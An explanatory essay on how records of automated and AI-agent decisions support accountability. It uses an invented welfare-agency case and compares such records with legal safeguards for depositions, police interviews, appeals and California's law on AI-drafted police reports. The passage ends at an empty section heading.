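# Records of automated decisions as a basis for oversight

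## What a record of an automated decision is, and why oversight needs one

Public bodies and companies use software to make or prepare decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment. Some have also begun to use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can take actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing files or issuing payments. When somebody disputes a decision, a person who was not there has to find out what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who is responsible for it. A record of the decision is the material that makes this possible, but the person who needs it rarely chose what it contains.

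### The terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, that software takes or that a person takes relying on software output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has a narrower special rule that covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much of the software in use supplements human judgment and so appears to fall outside that rule. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a wider definition, which includes software that only supplies information to a human decision-maker. The wider definition is better for oversight because an official who approves whatever the software proposes has formally made a decision, but nobody can understand that decision without examining the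 software.

A log is a list of events that a system writes automatically, in order, as it runs. A record is everything an organisation keeps about a decision so that others can examine it later: logs, inputs, outputs, documents and traces of what people did. A transcript is an ordered text of what people said or did in a proceeding, or of what an AI agent did in a run.

An auditor can sometimes learn much more from a decision record than from a log. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that decides how to serve an AI agent's requests. It compares the layer's full decision record with the log of an ordinary admission checker, which receives one proposal, admits or rejects it, and records the verdict. Of six questions an auditor might ask, the log alone was enough to answer two, and the decision record was enough to answer all six. The log did not show what alternatives existed, which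 of several capabilities served the request, or whether deriving the decision again would give the same result. The record's perfect score is partly due to the test's design, since the same people chose the questions and built the record format. But the log fell short because the checker never received any alternatives to record.

Even a long record may leave out how the decision was made. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule was applied, to what material and with what limits. Later readers then take the outcome to mean more than it did, for example by reading "accepted" as "true".

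Four parties have an interest in a record. The keeper is the organisation that holds it, usually the one that made the decision. The subject is the person the decision is about. A reviewer is a court, regulator, auditor or official with the power to judge the decision from the record. An observer is an outsider, such as a journalist or researcher, who may see the process or the record but has no power to decide the case.

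### An invented example

The following case is an invention, and a deliberately ordinary one. A welfare agency runs a system that compares its claimants' data with files from employers. One day the system and a caseworker produce six events:

1. File match: the system links a claimant's data to an entry in an employer's file.
2. Inference: from that entry the system infers that she has income she did not declare.
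3. Proposal: the system proposes to stop her payment.
4. Draft: the system drafts the letter that will tell her so.
5. Approval: a caseworker approves the proposal and the letter in 40 seconds.
6. Letter sent: the agency sends the letter.

The agency is the keeper and the claimant is the subject. A tribunal that hears her appeal would be a reviewer, and a researcher whom the agency allows to study its matching system would be an observer. The employer fits none of these roles, although its file started the process and it may hold the only evidence that the file was wrong.

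### Accountability, and what a record contributes to it

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned. Today, authorities answer to citizens instead. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, links two parties. One, the actor, owes the other, the forum, an explanation and a justification of what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences may follow for the actor.

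The definition requires the actor to justify its conduct to a particular forum, which excludes propaganda and general information for the public. Transparency does not qualify either, because an agency can publish everything it holds without anyone in particular having the task of scrutinising it. Consequences need only be possible. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody, may still obtain redress.

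In the welfare case, the agency is the actor and the tribunal is a forum in the full sense. The claimant and the researcher are in a weaker position. Bovens leaves open whether clients, interest groups and citizens' panels are real forums, since they often lack any power to judge or sanction. That power also distinguishes a reviewer from an observer.

Bovens describes two problems that affect what a record keeper should keep. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that public bodies answer to several kinds of forum at once (he lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones), and each wants different information and applies its own criteria. The second, the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. A forum can avoid this second problem by holding the organisation as a whole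 to account, as courts often do, because it then does not need to know what each official did. If it wants to judge individuals by their own contributions, it needs a far more detailed record.

A log can provide evidence for such a procedure but cannot replace it, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examines 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers, to see which controls a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, and a way for an affected person to contest an action was clearly visible in one. These figures do not measure how deployed systems work, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and a control may exist without being publicly documented. Still, the people who build and study agents evidently write far more about monitoring them than about how anyone could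 object to what they do.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property a system has when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. The paper divides it into five dimensions, from the recoverability of actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. For the welfare agency, auditing begins when the claimant complains, but auditability depends on choices the agency made long before, such as whether the system stores the data fields on which it based the match.

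Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is hard to dispute as an account of what an auditor needs, though they have not yet demonstrated it with a complete audit of a deployed system. Their notion of accountability is narrower than Bovens's. It includes no consequences and no exchange between actor and forum, so a system could meet their definition while its owner answered to nobody. The claim also looks too strong under Bovens's definition, because a forum can hold an organisation to account for keeping no records. But the forum would then be judging the missing record, and might never learn whether the claimant had undeclared income.

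### A record is not an explanation of a model

An explanation of a model describes how it turned inputs into an output. It might identify which inputs raised or lowered a score, or what change to them would have reversed the result. Researchers have proposed a vast number of techniques for producing explanations, some apparently in response to a debate about whether the GDPR gives people a right to one.

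Cobbe and colleagues think this work focuses too narrowly on the model. A model is one element in a process that runs from commissioning a system to investigating its results, and the trouble with a decision often starts in the purpose for which an organisation uses the model, in a bad assumption, or in the way people work around it. Suppose the agency's system matched the claimant to another woman with the same name. The inference from wages to undeclared income would then be sound, but about the wrong person. Or suppose a manager set a target that left caseworkers under a minute for each case. No explanation of the model, however good, would reveal either fault.

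They take their alternative from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body mostly ask whether it reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. The courts check, for example, whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether the official made the decision or handed it over entirely to someone else. A reviewer can check such points without examining the model's internal workings, by looking at the factors its designers selected, the training data, the input data for this case and the output the official relied on. This requires the keeper to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedures. The welfare agency's manual may well require caseworkers to check every match against a payslip, but an approval in 40 seconds makes it doubtful that this caseworker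 did.

Explanations of models also raise a fairness problem, because they tend to leave the subject of a decision to understand and challenge the model. Cobbe and colleagues see no clear reason why members of the public should have to do that, especially when they had little choice about facing the system.

Their argument is legal and conceptual. They did not test whether reviewers with a full process record find more faults than reviewers with an explanation. They also concede that indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and can give reviewers too much material to work through. But the limits of after-the-event explanations support their argument. Such explanations estimate which inputs mattered, and according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), they do not always match how the model actually works and can lead to overconfidence. *Governed Reasoning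 for Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that institutions need a record of the reasoning as it occurred, rather than a summary constructed later.

An explanation can nevertheless tell a person why a system reached its decision, which a log cannot. The log of the welfare case would show that the system inferred undeclared income, but the claimant would have to guess why. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes the point about job applicants. An applicant who knows only that a system rejected her has nothing to challenge. If she learns that certain stand-ins for a protected characteristic lowered her score by a stated number of points, and that she would otherwise have advanced, she has a specific claim that the employer must answer. An explanation must therefore be useful as well as accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites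 the legal scholars Edwards and Veale for the view that telling someone correctly which inputs mattered explains little unless it helps her to challenge the decision, object to it or have an error put right.

With AI agents, the gap between recording that something happened and explaining why widens, because one step influences the next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a simulated chain of four steps. Two steps have no effect on the outcome. A third retrieves a value, and a final tool call passes that value on correctly nine times in ten; the outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call. Mahale applied two rules for identifying the decisive step to 60 runs. The first rule selects the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which was the tool call in every run. The second redraws a single step, holds all later chance events fixed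 and measures how much the outcome changes; it selected the retrieval in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, and a complete list of the four steps would not tell a reader which one the record keeper meant. This is a toy chain in a single author's draft, not a test of a deployed system, but it shows that explaining why an outcome occurred requires a method and a precise question, and that the second method works only if somebody saved the chance events.

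An honest explanation of a past decision needs a record to draw on. In a case about the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2025 that the firm responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A firm that kept no record of these can only reconstruct them or guess. But on Mahale's reading of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, people affected by certain high-risk systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, while the duty to keep logs will not apply until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also gives the December 2027 date for the requirements on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. For sixteen months, then, a person may demand an explanation from an organisation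 that has no duty under the Act to keep the logs needed to support it.

### What a reviewer would ask

Suppose the claimant appeals, insisting she never worked for that employer, and a reviewer opens the agency's file six months later. Nian and colleagues reduce the task to establishing what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The first two questions divide into smaller ones when applied to the six events.

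| Event | What the reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| File match | Which data fields did the system compare, and do they single out this claimant? How old was the employer's file? |
| Inference | What in the entry led the system to infer income, and would another date or amount have changed the result? |
| Proposal | Which rule lets the agency stop a payment on an inference? Did the system consider anything milder, such as asking for payslips? |
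| Draft | Do the reasons in the letter match the grounds for the proposal? |
| Approval | What did the caseworker have on the screen for those 40 seconds, and was refusal a practical option? |
| Letter sent | Did the agency send the text that the caseworker approved, and on what day did the payment stop? |

Responsibility is relevant to all six. If the match was wrong, the fault may lie with the employer that supplied the file, the company that wrote the matching software, the manager who set the pace of work or the caseworker who clicked. The reviewer would want to know whether anyone had altered the file since the day of the decision. The claimant would want to know how she can prove that she is not the woman in the employer's file when the agency holds the record of the match and she does not.

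## How legal proceedings make a record that others can rely on

The tribunal that hears the claimant's appeal has to rely on a file that her opponent wrote and keeps. Courts are used to a similar problem. Appeal judges rule on trials they did not attend, and juries hear about police interviews held in a closed room. Lawmakers and judges have gradually added safeguards to these records, each of which addresses a particular way a record can go wrong. The examples here come from the US federal courts and from police stations in England and Wales.

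### Making the record

In a deposition, US lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. There is usually no judge in the room, so an officer is responsible for the record. *Rule 28. Persons Before Whom Depositions May Be Taken*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, normally requires the officer to be authorised by law to administer oaths or appointed by the court. It excludes the parties' relatives, employees and lawyers, and anyone with a financial interest in the case. Justia's *Rule 30*, the text of the rule on how depositions run, requires the officer to record the testimony or supervise the person who does. The officer then certifies in writing that the witness took the oath and that the transcript is accurate. James Publishing's *Handling Federal Discovery*, a guide for lawyers, warns that a transcript without this certificate may be unusable.

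These provisions guard against partisanship, because someone with a stake in the case could drop an awkward answer or tidy up a hesitant one. If a lawyer objects to a question, or even to the officer's own qualifications, the officer notes the objection without ruling on it and the questioning continues, so a judge can later consider the answer and the objection together. The certificate covers only what the witness said, so the officer can truthfully certify the transcript even if the witness lied throughout the deposition.

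The officer must also open the deposition by stating the date, time and place and identifying everyone present. Without this statement, a later reader could not know whether the witness's employer was in the room. The rules for police interviews go a little further. The Home Office's *PACE Codes E and F 2018* (2018) contain the rules for recording interviews with suspects under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Under Code E, which covers audio recording, the interviewer asks those present to identify themselves aloud, so that a listener can match names to voices. The interviewer must also ask anyone who comes in later to say who they are and why they have entered. Officers who reasonably believe that giving their names would endanger them may use a warrant number instead, but someone must write down the reason.

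In a police interview, the police ask the questions, run the recorder and keep the recording, with no neutral officer involved. Code E compensates by giving the suspect a part in making the record. Where the recorder uses removable media, such as discs or memory cards, the interviewer unwraps them in the suspect's sight. When the interview ends, the interviewer seals one recording, known as the master, signs the label and asks the suspect to sign it too. The police work from a second copy. If the machine makes only one recording, they must copy it in front of the suspect, without the master leaving the suspect's sight.

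The police may not then break the seal on a master recording that is needed for a criminal trial or appeal. A representative of the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor, must be present when the seal is broken, and the defence should have a reasonable opportunity to attend. The defendant or the defence lawyer may then reseal the master and sign it again. These rules guard against later tampering by the police, who keep the recording. They also benefit the police, since one stated aim of Code E is to protect interviewers against unfounded allegations about what happened in the interview room.

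An intact recording can still miss something, such as an officer's threat in the corridor. Code E therefore requires the interviewer to announce every break on the recording, with the time and the reason. According to its guidance notes, the police may later have to satisfy a court that nothing during the break influenced the suspect's evidence. If the equipment fails and the whole interview is lost, the interviewer should seal the useless media in front of the suspect before starting again, because throwing them away would leave an unexplained gap in the record.

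Code E has a different procedure for networked recorders, which store the interview as a file. The suspect sees the interviewer save the file to the device and, where the equipment allows, transfer it to a remote server. The server keeps the file read-only, and only people with specific permission may open it. But there is no label for the suspect to sign and no seal that only a prosecutor can arrange to break. The suspect has to trust the police to run their server properly, although cryptographic methods can restore part of the protection the seal provided. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *PACE Code E* (2026) still has a section on sealing master recordings.

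### Checking and correcting the record

A neutral officer can mishear testimony, and sometimes only the witness will notice. Rule 30 therefore lets a witness review the transcript if the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends. The witness has 30 days to list any changes "in form or substance" and give reasons. The officer attaches the list to the transcript, leaving the original answers in place. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 30.05* similarly has the officer enter the changes and the witness's reasons, after which the witness signs.

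US courts disagree about how much a witness may change their deposition testimony. *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination* (Ruehlmann, 2012) describes how some courts accept any change, even one that contradicts the original answer, while others allow little more than corrections of typing errors. A broad right to make changes helps a witness who misunderstood a question, but it also lets a witness replace a damaging answer with a better one after a month's thought. James Publishing warns lawyers against making the changes themselves, because a court may treat this as fraud and dismiss the client's case. Keeping the original answer beside the change makes a broad right less dangerous, because a judge can see both versions and decide which to believe.

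Open court provides a different kind of check. Trials in the United States and England normally take place in public, and the US Constitution guarantees a public trial to anyone accused of a crime. People in the gallery hear what the court reporter hears, so they could contradict a falsified transcript. In a secret proceeding, the only witnesses may be the people who wrote the record. Police interviews are not public, but Code E forbids officers elsewhere from listening in secretly. A light must show when they are listening, and the interviewer must explain the light to the suspect.

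Some errors in the record surface only on appeal. Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reproduces in *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal*, covers how to correct them. If the parties disagree about whether the record truly discloses what happened, the trial court settles the matter. If the record omits or misstates something material by error or accident, the parties can agree on a correction, or either the trial court or the appeals court can order one.

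In a case before the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, the transcript of a trial day in February 2012 did not record the jury taking its oath, and an appellant argued that the jury had never taken it. The trial judge consulted the court reporter's stenographic notes, which did record the oath, and certified a corrected transcript in February 2014. The correction was easy because the judge had a second source, which the reporter had written during the trial, two years before anyone knew the oath would matter.

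*Tenenbaum v. Caldera*, a federal decision available in Counsel Stack's text, explains that Rule 10(e) makes the record match what happened in the trial court and does not let a party add material that court never saw. If there is no transcript, Rule 10(c) lets the appellant write a statement of the proceedings using the best available means, including memory. The other side may object, and the trial court approves the final version.

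The procedure works less well when the court or the reporter holds the only evidence of a mistake. Castro (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e)*, describes a circular problem. US law presumes that a certified transcript is correct, so a party who challenges it may lose for lack of contrary proof. But the party may be unable to get that proof, such as the reporter's backup recording, without first showing that the transcript is wrong. Castro suggests that a party who can identify the exact passage, propose a correction and explain why it matters should be able to have the source preserved and compared with the transcript, in private if necessary. He is a prisoner who alleges ten transcript discrepancies in his own pending appeal, and his proposal does not represent the views of the rules committee. The problem he describes does not depend on the merits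 of his case, however, and it closely resembles the welfare claimant's position.

### Judging from the record

An appeal court normally considers only the papers and exhibits from the trial court, the transcript, and the list of entries in the case. An appellant who claims that a finding lacks support must supply a transcript of all the evidence relevant to it, not just the favourable parts. The law firm Robins Kaplan attributes the restriction to the appeal court's task of correcting errors. New evidence on appeal would change the basis on which the ruling is judged, and the trial judge could hardly have erred about evidence that nobody presented to her. The restriction also prevents one side from winning on evidence that the other side never had a chance to test.

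A rule of US administrative law, from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), applies similar discipline to reasons. A utility holding company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, to reorganise. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud and conceded that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert these shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could. They would get back only what they had paid, plus 4 per cent interest. The Commission's stated ground was that earlier court decisions on trustees' duties forbade such purchases.

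The Supreme Court read those decisions and found that they did not support the Commission's order. The Commission also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule against trading by managers. The Court accepted that the Commission might have the power to adopt such a rule, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. Otherwise lawyers could supply a justification that had played no part in the decision, and the court would be approving a judgment the agency had never made.

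This rule does not apply to every decision-maker. An appeal court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for a wrong reason, because it can usually settle the legal point itself and sending the case back would be wasteful. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. An agency is different because Congress has entrusted certain judgments to it alone, and a court that supplied the missing reasons would be making those judgments itself.

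Three justices dissented. Justice Black thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the majority was merely asking for more words. He warned that a demand for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". Later events gave his view some support. The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result with reworked reasons, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The rule requires an agency to state its real reasons when it makes a decision, but the agency can still make the same decision again with better reasons.

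### Carrying the safeguards over to automated decisions

Each of these safeguards has a rough counterpart for automated decisions. The last column of the table shows what the counterpart lacks.

| Safeguard in legal proceedings | Counterpart for an automated decision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral officer records and certifies | Logging software that the deciding system cannot alter, or an outside service that keeps the log | A person without a stake in the case who answers for errors |
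| Statement of who is present | List of the people, models, tools and data sources that contributed | Managers and suppliers whose choices came earlier |
| Sealed master copy | Tamper-evident copy, preferably outside the keeper's control | The subject's presence when the keeper made it |
| Witness reviews the transcript | Subject sees the data about her and can attach corrections | Any memory of the system's inference to check it against |
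| Open court | Access for observers to the process or to a sample of records | Strangers who saw this decision as it happened |
| Correction on appeal | Procedure for correcting an entry while keeping the original | A second source, such as a reporter's notes |
| Appeal confined to the record | File that the keeper freezes on the day of the decision | The subject's own evidence |
| Decision judged on the reasons given at the time | Reasons that the system stores with each decision | Assurance that the stored reasons produced the result |

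The most obvious difference is that no neutral officer makes the record. In the welfare case, the agency's system both makes the inference and logs it, so one fault can make both wrong. A company could have an outside service keep its logs, but that service would still receive only what the company's software sent it, whereas a court reporter hears the witness directly.

In many disputes about automated decisions, the keeper of the record is also the opposing party. The police interview is therefore a better model than the courtroom, because Code E does not assume that the police are neutral. But almost all of its safeguards depend on the suspect being present. The welfare claimant was not present when the system matched her data, and she first learned of the decision from the letter. She can check the finished record for errors about herself, but she cannot tell whether it is the same record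 that existed on the day of the decision.

If a court transcript goes missing, the lawyers, judge and witnesses can put together an account from memory. Nobody can do the same for how an automated system inferred undeclared income, because nobody watched it happen. A caseworker who approved hundreds of the system's proposals that month is unlikely to remember the 40 seconds she spent on this one. Details that the system did not save at the time may therefore be lost permanently, so the case for automatic recording is stronger than it is for a hearing.

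For the same reason, it would be unfair to apply the closed-record rule to welfare decisions unchanged. Both sides at a trial call witnesses, submit exhibits and object to each other's evidence, so it is reasonable to hold them to the resulting record. The agency compiled the welfare file alone, before the claimant knew there was a dispute. A tribunal could still hold the agency to its file and its original reasons while letting the claimant add payslips or a letter from the employer. This would follow the logic of *Chenery*, which restricts the body that made the decision and not the person harmed by it.

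The *Chenery* rule binds US federal agencies, not private lenders or employers, but it is a useful standard for automated decisions because it rules out reasons produced after the fact. An organisation that faces a complaint can run an explanation tool on its model months after the decision and present the output as the reason, which is close to what the Commission's lawyers tried. Storing reasons with each decision is better, but software can attach the same standard sentence to every refusal, and that sentence may have as little to do with the outcome as a reason produced later.

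The last difficulty is the number of decisions. A deposition occupies an officer, several lawyers and a witness for hours, and nobody could arrange that for millions of decisions. Software can store an entry for every decision at little cost, but reviewing the entries is hard. If subjects disputed one decision in a hundred, a system that made a million decisions a year would generate 10,000 disputes, and Justice Black's worry about minutiae would apply to every file. A human signature also means less when an official has to provide hundreds a day. But a reviewer who can compare thousands of records may notice a problem that no single court transcript or appeal would reveal, such as the matching software regularly confusing people with the same name.

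### How accurate human transcripts are

A transcript can meet every legal safeguard and still be wrong, because a neutral and honest officer may not understand the speaker. To be certified, US court reporters must transcribe with 95 or 98 per cent accuracy, depending on the certifying organisation. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the certification tests do not cover nonstandard dialects, and examined how well working reporters in Philadelphia transcribed African American English.

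According to Vice, 27 certified reporters each transcribed 83 recorded sentences of everyday speech. The nine speakers, from Philadelphia, Jersey City and Harlem, had grown up with the dialect, and all had had some contact with the criminal justice system. The reporters averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy, far below their certified level.

That average understates the damage, because one wrong word can make a whole sentence inaccurate. Language Magazine reports that only 59.5 per cent of the transcribed sentences were accurate and that 11 per cent made no sense at all. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) adds that errors changed the content of what the speaker said in 31 per cent of the 2,241 transcriptions (27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences). In one example from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019),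 "been got transferred" became "Ben, got transferred". A stressed "been" places an event in the distant past in African American English, but the transcript changed it to a man's name.

The reporters' race and experience made no difference, according to Penn Today's *How to think about African-American English*, so hiring more experienced reporters would probably not solve the problem. Jones and colleagues opposed using translators and wanted certification tests to include the dialect. Their results come from one city and from isolated recordings, so they don't give an error rate for real transcripts. A reporter in court hears sentences in context and can ask a witness to repeat an answer. The results still show that a certificate of accuracy is only as reliable as the test behind it, and that a group of speakers can get a worse record without anyone intending it.

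The same could easily happen with automated decisions. An agency might test its matching software on all its files together and report an excellent average result, even though the software performs badly on names from one language. Separate results for each group would show the problem, as they did in Philadelphia.

### When software drafts the record

Police forces have begun to use language models to write reports. *SB 524*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how products such as Axon's Draft One and Truleo work. An officer uploads body-camera footage, and the software drafts a narrative from the audio alone. The officer then fills in bracketed gaps, edits the text and signs it. Because the software doesn't use the video, officers are encouraged to describe aloud what is happening. If nobody mentions that a man raised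 his hands, the draft will omit it, even if the camera filmed it.

There is little evidence on tools that draft officers' reports. The committee knew of only one randomised trial of whether they save time, and it found no measurable difference in how long officers spent on reports. The trial did not measure how many mistakes the drafts contain. Similar tools that write notes of doctors' consultations seem to save doctors between 5 and 20 minutes a day.

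The committee had testimony about accuracy but no measurements. In May 2025, a healthcare worker told legislators that software had described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" in the medical notes after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. This anecdote illustrates how such a system can go wrong, but it cannot establish how often this happens. A police detective had claimed that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard". The committee disagreed because the model infers what a report of this kind would probably contain, rather than simply transcribing.

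These mistakes are harder to spot than a stenographer's. Taylor Jones told Vice that some of the Philadelphia errors were harmless because nobody could make sense of them. A reader who sees a garbled sentence knows something is wrong and can ask for the notes. But "intravenous drug user" is fluent and plausible in a medical file, so a later reader would have no reason to doubt it unless the keeper had saved the audio or the underlying transcript.

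California's response is Senate Bill 524, which the California Public Defenders Association sponsored and two police organisations opposed. Senator Arreguín introduced it in February 2025. The Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 17 on 8 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). The governor signed it on 10 October, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It has been section 13663 of the state's Penal Code since 1 January 2026.

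The text, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to any official police report that an officer or other member of an agency writes wholly or partly with AI. It has four main requirements:

- The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer who prepared it must sign to confirm having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI produced alone, for as long as it keeps the report.
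- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report.

The signature resembles a court reporter's certificate, except that the officer may have been involved in the arrest and is hardly neutral. The first draft partly makes up for this because, like the original answers in a deposition, it remains available beside the later version. A defence lawyer who obtains both can see whether the officer removed a false statement, added a new fact or signed the machine's text unchanged. Under the law, the draft does not count as the officer's own statement. This is sensible, since an officer who deletes a detail the machine invented should not have to answer for it in court as if it were earlier testimony.

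Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required agencies to keep every draft, not only the first. As Arreguín introduced it, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would also have required the audit trail to name anyone who changed the report. Under the final law, an officer can have the software produce a second and third draft, and the agency may delete both. If a supervisor rewrites a paragraph before the officer signs, comparing the first draft with the final report will reveal the new paragraph but not who wrote it. Section 13663 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not require the agency to keep the footage. It also does not give the accused a right to see the draft, so that right has to come from other rules on disclosure.

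One change during 2025 strengthened the bill. The version that the committee analysed in July placed the duty to maintain the audit trail on the software program. The final text places it on the police agency, which, unlike a program, can answer to a court for a missing file. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has since passed the requirements on to its staff in an internal instruction, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

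A similar law for the welfare agency would require it to keep the system's proposal and draft letter exactly as the software produced them, along with the caseworker's name and a reference to the employer's file. The claimant's lawyer could then establish that the caseworker had changed nothing. The lawyer still would not know whether the caseworker had opened the employer's file before approving the proposal, because a law of this kind does not require a record of what the caseworker looked at.

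## What a record must contain, and how long it must be kept

Whoever keeps the records has to choose what to record before anyone knows what a dispute will be about. If an agency's software doesn't log which documents a caseworker opens, nobody can add that detail once a claimant appeals. One way to choose is to go through each stage of a system's life, from the decision to buy it to the last complaint about it, and ask what a reviewer might need. Another is to start from the judgment an auditor will have to make and work back to the evidence. EU law takes neither approach. It sets periods for keeping records but specifies very little about what most of them should contain.

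### Recording the life of a system

The framework that Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability divides the process behind an automated decision into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

Commissioning covers everything that brings a system into existence, including defining the problem, assessing the likely effects and, often, buying software or services. Board minutes, consultants' reports, contracts and impact assessments belong in the record. In the welfare case, these documents might show that an adviser had warned the agency about claimants who share a name. Contracts matter because a supplier may hold information that the agency later needs. In one Australian case, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want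 record keepers to make sure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information.

During model building, developers collect and prepare data, then train and test the model. Some of their choices look technical but affect who is misjudged. The developers of a US system for predicting reoffending defended it as fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Critics objected that, among people who committed no further crime, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk at more than twice the rate for white defendants. A system cannot in practice meet both standards at once, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose and why. Cobbe and colleagues also want a record of the options that developers rejected.

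The decision-making stage includes deployment, use and consequences. The keeper would record how it trained its staff, which version of the software was running, what data went in, what came out and what the caseworker saw on the screen. It would also record what followed from the decision. If the agency tells a housing office that it has stopped a claimant's payment, the housing office may make a second decision based on the first. If the first decision was wrong, correcting it then helps the claimant only if someone knows which other offices received it.

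Investigation covers audits and disclosures. The keeper notes what each audit found, what changed as a result, and what information it released to whom.

Only some of the information from these stages is worth keeping, and Cobbe and colleagues propose four tests for choosing it. Information should be relevant to the people who will demand an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the level of detail they need, and comprehensible to them. A printout of a model's parameters may be accurate, but a welfare tribunal could do little with it. A partial record can also mislead. If the agency logs what its caseworkers do but not what its software does, errors caused by the software will look like caseworkers' mistakes.

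Cobbe and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe particular records, because the right ones depend on the system and its purpose. Their framework is therefore widely usable, but a keeper could follow it carefully and still not know whether its record would settle a given dispute.

### Working back from the verdict

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions of auditability for AI agents, based on what an auditor has to state at the end of an audit: which action is in question, in what context it happened, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each dimension needs its own kind of evidence and has at least one measure.

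The welfare case can show how the measures work. Suppose that every event should have four details in the log: the time, who or what acted, the material relied on, and the result. The log covers five of the six events and omits the draft letter. Two of the five entries are incomplete. The file match lacks the version of the employer's file, and the approval lacks the documents that the caseworker opened. The agency also has four rules:

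1. A caseworker must approve a stopped payment before the letter goes out.
2. The letter must go out within two days of the approval.
3. The employer's file must be less than three months old.
4. Payment may stop only after a person has viewed the claimant's bank statement.

| Dimension | Measure | Welfare log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record | 5/6 = 0.83 |
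| | Record fidelity: average share of the needed details, among recorded actions | (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1)/5 = 0.90 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: share of the phases of the process that the record shows | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| | Gap burden: amount of activity in the missing phases | 1 event |
| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle | 2/4 = 0.50 |
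| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed) | 0 |

The phases here are matching (which includes the inference), proposal, drafting, approval and dispatch. The attribution score is based on the assumption that the log links the approval and the letter to a caseworker, but links the match, the inference and the proposal only to the software, not to the official who ordered the run. Integrity scores 0 because the agency keeps the log in an ordinary database that its staff can edit. Nian and colleagues add three measures of how burdensome an audit would be: the delay before a breach becomes detectable, the average length of the recovered chain of responsibility, and the time needed to verify the record's integrity.

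Coverage and fidelity are separate measures because a log can list every action and still omit nearly everything about each one. This log does well on both. The first two rules require only the caseworker's name and the times of the approval and the letter, which the log includes, but the third and fourth rules depend on two details it lacks.

Under the formal definition, a run is auditable if all seven measures in the table meet thresholds that suit the deployment. Nian and colleagues do not say where to set them. Averages also hide the importance of particular rules. The agency could raise its decidability rate from 0.50 to 0.90 by adopting sixteen trivial rules that it can already check against its log, and still be unable to show whether anyone had viewed the bank statement.

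### Why one missing field matters

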